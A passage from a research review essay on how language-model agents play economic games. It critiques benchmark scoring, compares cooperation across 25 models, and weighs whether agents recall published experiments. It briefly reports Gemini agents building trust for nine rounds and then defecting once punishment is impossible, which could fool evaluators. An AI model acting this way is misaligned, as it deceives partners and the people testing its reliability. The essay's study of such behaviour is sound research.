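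The score runs from −1 to 1. In a game with a winner, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. An agent that wins 30 matches, draws 10 and loses 10 has 35 points to its opponent's 15, which gives a relative advantage of (35 − 15) ÷ 50 = 0.4.

This makes sense for Connect Four but has odd effects in the prisoner's dilemma, where the usual GTBench opponent plays tit-for-tat. The table shows three ways to play ten rounds against tit-for-tat, using Affonso and Bin Tareaf's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

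| Agent's play | Agent's points | Opponent's points | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Defects only in round ten | 32 | 27 | 0.08 |
| Defects in every round | 14 | 9 | 0.22 |

The agent that always defects gets the best score, even though it earns less than half as many points as the agent that always cooperates. People cooperate in many rounds of such games, so an agent that became more like them would tend to lose relative advantage.

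Measuring how close agents play to equilibrium creates a similar problem. Duan and colleagues used regret, which is how much more a player could have earned with a different strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4, the strongest model overall, had more regret than CodeLlama-34B because it cooperated more often.

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces γ-Bench, a set of eight games for groups of ten agents running on the same model. Each game is scored from 0 to 100 by how close the agents come to the choice the researchers consider optimal. In the beauty contest, where the equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, the score is 100 minus the average guess. GPT-3.5 agents guessed 34.6 on average and scored 65.4. People guess 36.7 on average in the first round, which would score 63.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.4, so its agents guessed below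 5 on average. A guess that low is good when the other players are copies of the same model, but it would usually lose among people new to the game.

Huang and colleagues take the average of 34.6 as a sign that GPT-3.5 plays more like people than like the equilibrium. But that average covers twenty rounds, and the agents started at about 50, well above the human first guess. When the researchers changed the target from two-thirds of the average to half, the agents' average stayed at 34.6, while the human average for that target is 27.

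The public goods game in γ-Bench gives the full 100 points to agents that contribute nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2. Yet GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.9 in the diner's dilemma, in which ten people split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all of them are worse off if everyone does. The benchmark rewards ordering the expensive dish, and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the cheap one.

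GPT-4 Turbo looked like a free rider in the public goods game and like a cooperator in the dinner game. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to caution about spending, since the model keeps its tokens in the first game and orders the cheaper meal in the second. A researcher who had run only one of these games would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the model tends to cooperate.

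A model's moves may also fail to reflect its plans. Duan and colleagues read 157 of GPT-4's turns against conventional programs and found that the most common error was a move that did not fit a reasonable plan. For example, GPT-4 tried to stop an attack from the front with pieces at the back of the board that could not reach it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro led γ-Bench with an overall score of 69.8, and GPT-4 led GTBench. Both rankings date from 2024 and are now only of historical interest, but the scoring problems remain because they come from the formulas, not the models.

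### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's 2026 study is the broadest comparison of dispositions, and it covers much newer models. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials with almost 827,000 decisions. Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap to run, played each other, copies of themselves and simple fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The design as described should have produced about 58,000 trials, roughly 6,000 more than the published total.

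The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 0.06. Scores for strategic depth, which covers games such as the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of 0.11. Affonso suggests that models learn this kind of competence from the mathematics and logic in their training text, which is largely the same across developers.

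GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, a large gap of 70 percentage points. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but such ratios are unstable when one of the numbers is close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have fallen to about 24, while the gap would hardly have changed.

Affonso uses the term "strategic personality" for a profile that holds across games. The evidence for such a broad profile is mixed. Models that cooperated more also tended to show more trust, but they did not demand less when bargaining over how to divide something. In a statistical analysis of all the games, the two main dimensions together explained only about 35% of the variation between models.

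### How much depends on the opponent

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated immediately after its opponent cooperated and immediately after its opponent defected. The labels in the table are Affonso's.

| Model | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
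| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | None of these |

These rates describe a disposition better than the overall figures do. An agent with the rates of Claude Opus 4.6 will cooperate in about 75% of rounds if its opponents cooperate in 80%, in 49% if they cooperate in half, and in 22% if they cooperate in 20%. Its overall cooperation rate therefore depends largely on how often its opponents cooperate.

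Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated just under 40% of the time, and its four larger models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation increases with a model's capability, but part of the 30-point gap may come from the opponents the models faced. The Haiku models also played other language models, including some that almost always defected, while the larger ones played only fixed strategies. This objection does not apply to GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated even with opponents that had just cooperated.

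The labels are less reliable than the rates. Affonso separates grudge-holders from strict reciprocators by how rarely they cooperate after a defection, but GPT-4.1 is labelled a reciprocator even though it cooperates after a defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The second column also cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because both defect immediately after a defection and differ only once the opponent starts cooperating again. A programmed opponent that defects once and then cooperates, like the one Akata and colleagues used, tests for that difference directly.

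### The last round

Affonso found three patterns in games of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round one and did so 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% throughout. None of the three ended within the human range of 10% to 20%.

Affonso suggests that training has made cooperation a goal in itself for Claude, so it keeps cooperating when nobody can punish a defection. The explanations Claude wrote alongside its moves refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso concedes that Claude may instead just not be applying backward induction to these decisions.

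Ordinary reciprocity could produce the same figure. At the conditional rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Some of the fixed strategies always defect, so its decline from almost 100% may be retaliation against those opponents rather than a response to the game ending. Researchers could check by looking only at games in which the opponent had cooperated in all nine earlier rounds.

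Gemini's drop is easier to interpret, because reciprocity cannot explain a fall to exactly zero in the one round after which no punishment is possible. The models' written explanations changed at the same point, from words like "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". A selfish player who had been building a reputation would behave this way. A company testing such an agent in games with no fixed end could therefore mistake it for a reliable partner.

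### Changes between generations

If dispositions come from training, they may change whenever a developer trains a new model. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next and rose from one generation of Google's to the next.

| OpenAI's small models | Cooperation (%) | Google's Flash models | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 |
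| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | | |

OpenAI's headline drop in cooperation, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Cooperation also fell steeply within each size, from 50.3% to 6.3% for the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% for the Nano models. But these are all small models. GPT-5.4, a large model that OpenAI released later, cooperated 48.4% of the time, although it faced only the fixed strategies. The figures do not show that OpenAI's models in general have become uncooperative.

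Affonso also warns companies about upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Defection nearly doubled between these two models, from about 50% to 94%, which would be a serious surprise for anyone who relied on the older model to negotiate. Affonso mistakenly says that the newer model would defect 33 times as often. Cooperation fell by that factor between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Affonso concludes that the developer predicts a model's cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Much of the support for this comes from Anthropic's models. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso also compared the wording of more than 41,000 of the models' explanations. Anthropic's models resembled one another closely, but each of the OpenAI models examined was closer to some other developer's models than to its own family. Across all developers,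 there was almost no grouping by developer.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are a weak basis for predicting how their successors will play, because cooperation changed so much between earlier generations.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Models that reason more might cooperate less, because they are more likely to notice that defecting pays in any single round.

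One result in γ-Bench supports this view. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its score rose by 14.9 points in the public goods game, meaning the agents contributed less to the common pool, and by 78.5 points in the diner's dilemma, meaning they ordered the expensive dish far more often.

In two closer comparisons from Affonso's data, extended reasoning had little effect on cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time, and its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. The standard versions also wrote some text while deciding, so neither comparison shows how the models would play with no reasoning at all.

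Reasoning may matter most for a model that would otherwise ignore the payoffs, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done. For later models, their goals could matter more than how long they reason. An agent whose goal is to benefit the group can reason its way to contributing, but Gemini's last-round defections show that an agent can also reason its way to cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

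### Groups of hundreds

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided the expense of prompting hundreds of agents in every round. They had each model write its strategy once, in words, and then turn it into a computer program that played the game. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

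The models interpreted the same instruction differently. The researchers ran the public goods strategies through every possible history of a short four-player game. Strategies meant to serve the group cooperated 68% of the time if Claude had written them, 67% if GPT had and 39% if Gemini had. But groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies did much better than groups of Claude's or GPT's, because Gemini's contributed far more in every round until the last, when they were slightly more likely to defect.

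That resembles the pattern Affonso found in larger Gemini 3 models, although Willis and colleagues used a different model, a different game, and programs instead of round-by-round prompts. Agreement across such different methods is some of the best evidence that a developer's models can share a disposition.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher earnings. After 2,000 generations, they measured the population's total earnings on a scale from 0%, the lowest total the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

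| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games. The researchers warn that widespread use of AI assistants could cause a race to the bottom.

The games' payoffs contribute to this result. In the public goods game, each unit contributed is doubled and shared equally among the group. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of each unit and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back 2 ÷ 64, or about 0.03, and loses 0.97. Selfish players would therefore have a greater advantage in the larger group whether language models or people had written the strategies. An experiment that kept the loss at 0.5 in both groups would show how much of the collapse comes from group size itself.

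The selfishness in these populations also came from the prompts. The simulation shows which instructions spread when users copy what succeeds, and a model's disposition affects the outcome mainly through how the model carries out those instructions.

### When the other player is human

Researchers observed most of these dispositions in games against programs or other models. Agents that work for customers will often deal with people, who may treat agents differently than they treat each other. In a large online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative, and coordinated less well, when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less with such players than it did with friendly programs, even though its disposition hasn't changed.

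Conversation may help people cooperate with a model. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with no fixed last round. Participants could chat with the model, either before every round or only before the first. They cooperated often, and at first about as much as 108 people who had played each other in an earlier experiment.

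Researchers know less about how quickly agents and people adjust to each other. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), models played a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies and did about as well as the best of them. In a further test, when the opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models took 3.7 rounds on average to adjust and people took 5.4.

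However, only ten people took part, and the paper contradicts itself. According to its introduction, the models adapted more slowly than people, but its results show the opposite. The text also says that people cooperated more than the models after the switch, but the reported rates are 62% for people and 67% for the models. Some of the average payoffs are above 4 for players who cooperated in about 80% of rounds. If the payoffs are points per round, this is impossible under the stated rules, because cooperating never earns more than 3. It is still unclear whether language models adapt to a changing opponent faster than people do.

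## Whether the agents interact or recall experiments they have read

Language models learn from text that includes papers and textbooks on the games researchers ask them to play. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth may be working out which choice benefits it, or it may be repeating a pattern described many times in its training text. When the training data includes an experiment or its results, researchers call this contamination or data leakage. It most weakens claims about groups, because if every agent has already learned how an experiment usually ends, a group reaching that outcome is not a discovery.

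### The objection to the naming game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, directed this objection at Ashery and colleagues, whose agents settled on a common letter. Their argument has three premises:

1. The models recognise the prompt as a coordination game.
2. They know that a player in such a game should repeat a choice that has just succeeded.
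3. They know that such games converge on one option.

If all three are true, a population of these models would converge whether or not it had formed a convention of its own. "Observationally equivalent" means that the published data fit both explanations equally well. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that the agents did recall earlier experiments.

To test the premises, Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each. These included Llama 3 70B, which Ashery and colleagues had used, and a later version of the Claude model they had used. Barrie and Törnberg asked each model whether the set-up resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications. Most models recognized the set-up as a coordination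 game and identified the best move. Many, though fewer, predicted global convergence.

The questions made this easier, because one suggests that there is a theory to name and another assumes that the game converges. The answers show what a model can produce when asked about theory, which may differ from what influences its choice of a letter. In the original experiment, the agents had to give the letter first and could write only six tokens in all, so they had no room to discuss theory. They could still have drawn on what they had learned without writing it down.

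The second premise also requires no knowledge of the literature, because the prompt gives the payoffs and anyone who understands them will repeat a choice that has just worked.

### Did the program delete the losing names?

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program used the classical game's "pruning" rule, in which players who match delete all their other names, so later matches on the same name were trivially more likely.

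The evidence is against them. They cite line 75 of NG_module.py, in the copy of the code that Barrie posted online as *AI-norms* (cjbarrie). The code's notes describe this file as one of two scripts that generate data for the theoretical model, which Ashery and colleagues plotted beside their LLM results for comparison. The cited line therefore probably belongs to the simulation of the classical game, where pruning is supposed to happen.

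The methods that Ashery and colleagues describe for the LLM agents are incompatible with a rule that deletes the losing names after a match. An agent saw the full list of names in every interaction, along with its last five rounds, including the failures, and could choose any name. After a single match, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time, whereas deletion would have made it 100%. The clearest evidence is that Llama 3.1 populations that started in complete agreement on Q moved to M without any committed agents. Deletion would have left those agents with only Q to choose from.

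Strangely, Ashery and colleagues did not use this defence. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, they call the rule integral to the naming game and say they implemented it accordingly, which is hard to reconcile with their own methods. They argue instead that pruning could not make consensus trivial, because different pairs first agree on different names, and that the interesting question is how the whole group comes to share one.

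### Which replies succeed

To address contamination, Ashery and colleagues first report in the *Reply* that they asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player, as the prompt implies. When GPT-4.1 predicted "global" convergence in the test by Barrie and Törnberg, it described two players who would "lock in" to their first successful choice. If agents did that, different pairs would lock in to different letters and the group would never agree, so this strategy cannot explain the agreement seen in the experiment.

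Consensus also does not emerge if no agent locks in for good and each follows the rule a critic could call sensible, which is to repeat a success and copy the partner after a failure. Suppose that 14 agents are using M and 10 are using Q. When two agents match, both keep their letter. When an M agent meets a Q agent, each switches to the other's letter, so the totals stay at 14 and 10 however long they play.

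Llama 3.1 agents followed almost exactly this rule after their first interaction. The population reached agreement because the agents departed from the rule, mainly when their memories held more interactions. For example, they sometimes kept their letter after two failures in a row. The agents may have learned those responses from text too, but "repeat what works" does not by itself explain the agreement.

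Ashery and colleagues also argue that committed minorities could not have overturned a convention if the agents were following a memorised script. The argument rules out only a script that fixes the winning letter in advance. An agent that tries to match its recent partners will switch once enough of them use the other letter. The literature also describes tipping points, so an agent that recalled it perfectly would expect them.

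The Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned Q are better evidence, because they did so even though every agent remembered five successes with Q and the models' own advice is to repeat a success. Collective bias is also hard to attribute to recall, since no earlier experiment could have taught Llama 3 populations to prefer M to Q. Ashery and colleagues say they chose a game with interchangeable options partly for this reason. In their informal tests with the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models' answers cited published research as the basis for their choices.

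They also point out that models in prisoner's dilemmas often play like neither typical people nor rational agents. This shows that models do not copy everything they have read, but it is not evidence about the naming game.

Barrie and Törnberg are right that convergence alone is a modest finding, since players who know they should match will often end up matching. But their objection does not explain which letter wins or how stable it is. Those findings are about the agents themselves. If the agents were recalling experiments they had read, that would be a more serious problem for anyone using the same populations to learn about people.

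### What would a model recall?

Testing for recall is hard without specifying what the model is supposed to recall. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model that reproduces the textbook solution will always defect, while one that reproduces the average human result will cooperate about 37% of the time. A model that draws on general advice about fairness may nearly always cooperate.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solution. Teo treats a human decision as the choice that theory prescribes plus a correction, δ, for the limits on how much people can compute. For instance, people asked to guess two-thirds of the average stop after a step or two of reasoning. A model trained on the worked solution can skip the computation, so its δ should be close to zero in famous games. In a game whose solution is not in its training data, it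 should make errors that differ from people's.

This fits the beauty contest, in which newer models guess closer to the equilibrium than people do, but it fits cooperation and giving badly. In one study from Teo's own survey of earlier work, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, well above the human average, and gave more than people do in the dictator game. A model that had retrieved the theoretical solution would have defected and kept all the money.

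*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) offers some indirect evidence that a game's fame affects how well models play it. Models typically do well in classic games that require thinking ahead about other players, but in the less familiar 11–20 game they reasoned two levels below the typical human participant. This corresponds to asking for 19 shekels, whereas people most often ask for 17. Models may do better in the classic games because they have read the solutions. But a cautious player would also ask for 19, which is only one shekel less than the guaranteed maximum, so the result does not settle whether fame explains the difference.

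### When the famous result stops paying

A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour loses money. An agent that follows its incentives should then change its behaviour, while one that follows a remembered pattern should not. Bin Tareaf built this test into SILICA, the benchmark used for the comparison with human results described at the beginning. SILICA contains five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with punishment, a set of bargaining games, the 11–20 game and a naming game. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models, all with publicly available weights and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

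Each game comes in four versions: the standard game, one with a new cover story, one with a new story and new numbers, and one in which players no longer gain by producing the famous result. In this last version, for example, cooperation always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma, and players in the naming game earn points by choosing different names.

The ultimatum game gives the most detailed results. A responder who rejects an offer normally gets nothing, but in the altered version gets 40 points out of 100, and so should reject anything below 40. People usually reject offers below about a third of the sum, so a model that had memorised the human threshold would differ from one that followed the payoffs only on offers between 30 and 40.

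The first design hardly tested that range, because the same model played both roles and in seven of nine cases never made itself such an offer. Bin Tareaf then had every model respond to the same nine offers, which ranged from 10 to 50 points and included 33 and 37, with twenty games for each. The table shows how the threshold above which each model accepted an offer changed when rejection began to earn 40 points.

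| Change in the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to the right place | 1 |
| Moved up, but not to the right place | 2 |
| Moved down | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | 1 |
| No threshold in the altered game | 3 |

Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group trained in reasoning, succeeded. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more.

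The count of one may be slightly harsh. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models in the second row, moved its threshold from 33 to 40. If the threshold is the highest offer a model rejects, as Bin Tareaf uses the word for another model, the move doesn't reduce its payoff, because accepting 40 and rejecting it give the same payoff.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of memory. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those would have earned it 7 and 3 more points. That threshold is close to the human one. But Qwen3-32B showed no threshold in the standard game, where people's rejections became famous. If it had memorised the human threshold, it should have used it there too. It may instead have responded to the higher score for rejecting low offers, but set its new threshold slightly too low.

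Most of the other failures do not look like recall either. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Two other models rejected almost everything in the standard game, where accepting always earns more. Neither the literature nor the payoffs would explain this. An average rejection rate would hide the problem, because a model that rejects everything scores well whenever rejection is right.

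The altered prisoner's dilemma gives better evidence of a remembered pattern. Cooperation earned more in every round, including the last, but three of ten models still defected in the final round. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine but did so in 32% of final rounds. In the standard game, players do have a reason to defect in the last round, and accounts of that game describe defection at the end. Qwen3-32B probably learned to associate final rounds with defection and applied the association where it made no sense.

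### Agreement without negotiation

SILICA's naming game at first seemed to confirm the suspicion that agents do not negotiate. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five models for which Bin Tareaf kept detailed records, the first twenty interactions were all matches, always on the first name in the list. Agents choosing at random among ten names would match one time in ten.

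Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than forming one. But all the agents had seen the names in the same order. Agents that pick the first item on a list will agree immediately, even if they have never read about conventions and ignore each other.

In a follow-up, each agent saw its own shuffled list. The five models that had agreed instantly now took between 75 and 129 interactions, and Gemma-2 went from 130 to 250. They still converged on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Qwen2.5-7B was affected most, reaching agreement in only two of three runs and taking 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill took no longer than before but settled on E instead of A.

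The follow-up also changed how the program handled replies it could not parse, which may explain some of the slowdown. Even the slowest model that reached agreement was about twice as fast as the classical naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. The agents' shared preferences therefore still contributed to agreement in the shuffled runs, but so did interaction.

These results identify a third explanation for instant agreement that neither side of the dispute had considered, a shared habit unrelated to the literature. They do not undermine the main experiment by Ashery and colleagues, who had already shuffled the list for each agent in every interaction. Their agents rarely matched at first and, in the two-letter game, had no significant first preference.

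Bin Tareaf grades convention formation in the naming game as robust partly because it "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching". But a convention depends on people wanting to match, and a group that converges regardless may be following a script or picking a favourite letter. If the agents kept agreeing when they lost points for it, the result would support Barrie and Törnberg, or the explanation from shared habits, more than the claim that agents form conventions.

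SILICA's evidence is also limited to small models. Its largest has 32 billion parameters, while Ashery and colleagues used models with about 70 billion as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result for reasoning comes from R1-Distill alone, which completed only part of the programme. A frontier model might respond to the altered payoffs much better than these did, and it might also recall the literature much better.

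### Recognition and behaviour

Newer models recognise many of the experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulation studies from 350 papers and gave the studies' instructions to six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models correctly inferred what the study was investigating in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models did so in 50.8%.

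The researchers conclude that more capable models are less suitable for replicating these experiments. But the pilot used a different and much smaller set of papers, which may explain part of the increase. Running the older models on all 576 studies would show how much of it comes from the models.

Recognition also varies widely by type of study. The six models identified the purpose about 95% of the time for bargaining studies, 91% for public goods studies and 63% for coordination games, though the review included only eight coordination studies. Only about one in eight studies of open-ended agent societies had a purpose that at least half of the models recognised. Simulated towns are therefore less exposed to this problem than ultimatum games.

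But a model may recognise a game without playing it differently. Bin Tareaf asked the twelve models, outside the game, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions. Their answers predicted none of the behavioural measures. This weakens Barrie and Törnberg's inference that a model that knows a game is reproducing what it knows. Still, twelve small models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and a model could follow a familiar pattern without being able to name it.

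### Games that nobody has played

Barrie and Törnberg argue that hiding a famous game behind unusual symbols is unlikely to work, because a model can still recognise the game's structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but note that researchers would first need a new model of human behaviour worth studying, and would then have to show that language models behave similarly. They consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data.

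A classic game can be given payoffs that a model has not seen, but general lessons about the game can still leak. A text that explains why players defect in one prisoner's dilemma explains it for all of them. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, maintains that classic games cannot leak because each is a class of games rather than one particular case. Yet one of its examples even uses the payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, as Affonso and Bin Tareaf did. The benchmark's 11 randomly generated games are a better safeguard, since few of them are likely to have a familiar story or a recommended way to play.

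Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tried to make memory useless by varying how long a game lasts. Language models and ten programmed strategies played prisoner's dilemmas that could end after any round, with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which changes what a player should do. Against an opponent who never forgives, defecting gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so it is the better choice only if the player expects less than one more round. A player can expect nine more rounds at 10%, three at 25% and a third of a round at 75%.

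This makes it harder to copy one strategy for every game. But the calculation is standard theory, and Payne and Alloui-Cros cite earlier work on games with varied horizons. A model could recall that a long future favours cooperation and a short one favours defection. The researchers also collected almost 32,000 written explanations, in which models discussed the likely length of the game and the opponent's strategy. These explanations also resemble the literature, so they are not enough on their own to rule out that the models were drawing on it.

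Their best argument against recall alone is that the models behaved differently when given identical prompts. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. If all the models were trained on the same papers about the prisoner's dilemma, those papers alone cannot determine how they play. The developers' later training may explain the difference, and may also affect which parts of the literature a model follows.

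The most direct answer to Barrie and Törnberg is to create new games and collect new human data. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes four such games. Three kept the strategic structure of the 11–20 game and its variants but had players choose from 1 to 10 and earn points instead of shekels. The researchers published all the prompts in advance, and the agents played before any human participants did, so no model could have read the human results.

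The researchers had fitted several groups of agents to human choices in the original 11–20 game. Agents whose prompts described ways of thinking strategically also predicted human choices well in the four new games. Agents with arbitrary prompts did no better than an unprompted baseline in at least two of them. The worst were simply told to pick numbers between 11 and 20, which made no sense when the options ran from 1 to 10.

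This means that recall of the human results cannot explain the successful predictions. Knowledge of the parent game still could, since three of the four games were close relatives of it. Teo proposes, but has not carried out, a stricter procedure in which researchers search major public datasets for a game's payoffs and names before testing any model on it. The procedure would not show how different a game has to be before knowledge of similar games stops helping, and people also rely on games they have played before.

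### People who have read the theory

Human participants can also know too much about an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the expected effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Barrie and Törnberg describe a human form of data leakage. They say economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games, and they attribute the finding to a 1991 paper by John Carter and Michael Irons.

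That paper is a weaker parallel than it sounds. Its experiment used an ultimatum game, not a coordination game. Economics students played more selfishly, but Carter and Irons attributed this more to who chooses economics than to what the course teaches.

Many of the human results with which researchers compare the agents, including the distribution of choices in the 11–20 game, come from studies of economics students, some of whom had probably studied game theory themselves. Researchers can check whether this affects the results by recruiting people who have never taken an economics course. To do the same with a language model, they would have to train one on text that excludes the experiments.

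## Whether agreement in averages extends to individuals and decision rules

Suppose three groups of people play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. In the first group, half the players always cooperate and half never do. In the second, every player tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. In the third, each pair starts with one player cooperating and the other defecting, and each player then copies the other's last move, so they take turns cooperating. In all three groups, an average of 50% of players cooperate in each round.

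| Group | Average cooperation | Standard deviation of players' own rates | Cooperation with a partner who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| Coin-tossers | 50% | about 16 points | 50% |
| Copiers | 50% | 0 points | 100% after the first round |

Researchers can therefore compare agents with people at four levels: the average, its trajectory from round to round, the spread between individuals, and the decision rule, which is how a player's next choice depends on what has happened so far. The three groups share an average and a trajectory but differ in spread and decision rules. The average may be enough to predict how much a group will pay into a common pot, but predicting what happens when a few free riders join also requires the decision rule.

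Variety among agents is easy to produce. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with Myers-Briggs personas cooperated 49% of the time, about as often as players choosing at random (50%), but the paper reports a standard deviation of 17.6 for the agents and 2.6 for the random players. Only a comparison with human data can show whether this variety resembles the variety among people.

### A human experiment repeated with agents

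Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at all four levels in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They repeated a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round.

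Each player chose one action per round, which applied to all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and players otherwise earned nothing. This is milder than the standard prisoner's dilemma, because someone whose neighbours all defect loses nothing by cooperating. The prompts labelled the actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

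The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation varied widely between them, so the researchers continued with a version of Llama 4, whose overall results were closest to the human data. Choosing the best of nine makes a good match in the average and trajectory more likely, even if none of the models plays like a person. The spread and the decision rule are fairer tests because the researchers did not use them to select the model.

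| Network | Human average | Agent average | Human standard deviation | Agent standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The agents reproduced the general trajectory of human cooperation, which fell early and then levelled off. With fixed neighbours, their cooperation was similar on both networks, as people's had been. The correlation between the agents' and people's cooperation rates over the rounds ranged from 0.44 to 0.62, but any two curves that fall and then level off will correlate. For changes from one round to the next, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.36.

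Cooperation rates varied less from agent to agent than from person to person in all four conditions, though only slightly less on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. On the lattice, the agents varied about as much as chance alone would produce. If identical players each cooperated with a probability of 0.291 in every round, their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 0.064, close to the agents' 0.069. People's standard deviation was 0.170, so they differed from one another far more than chance can explain.

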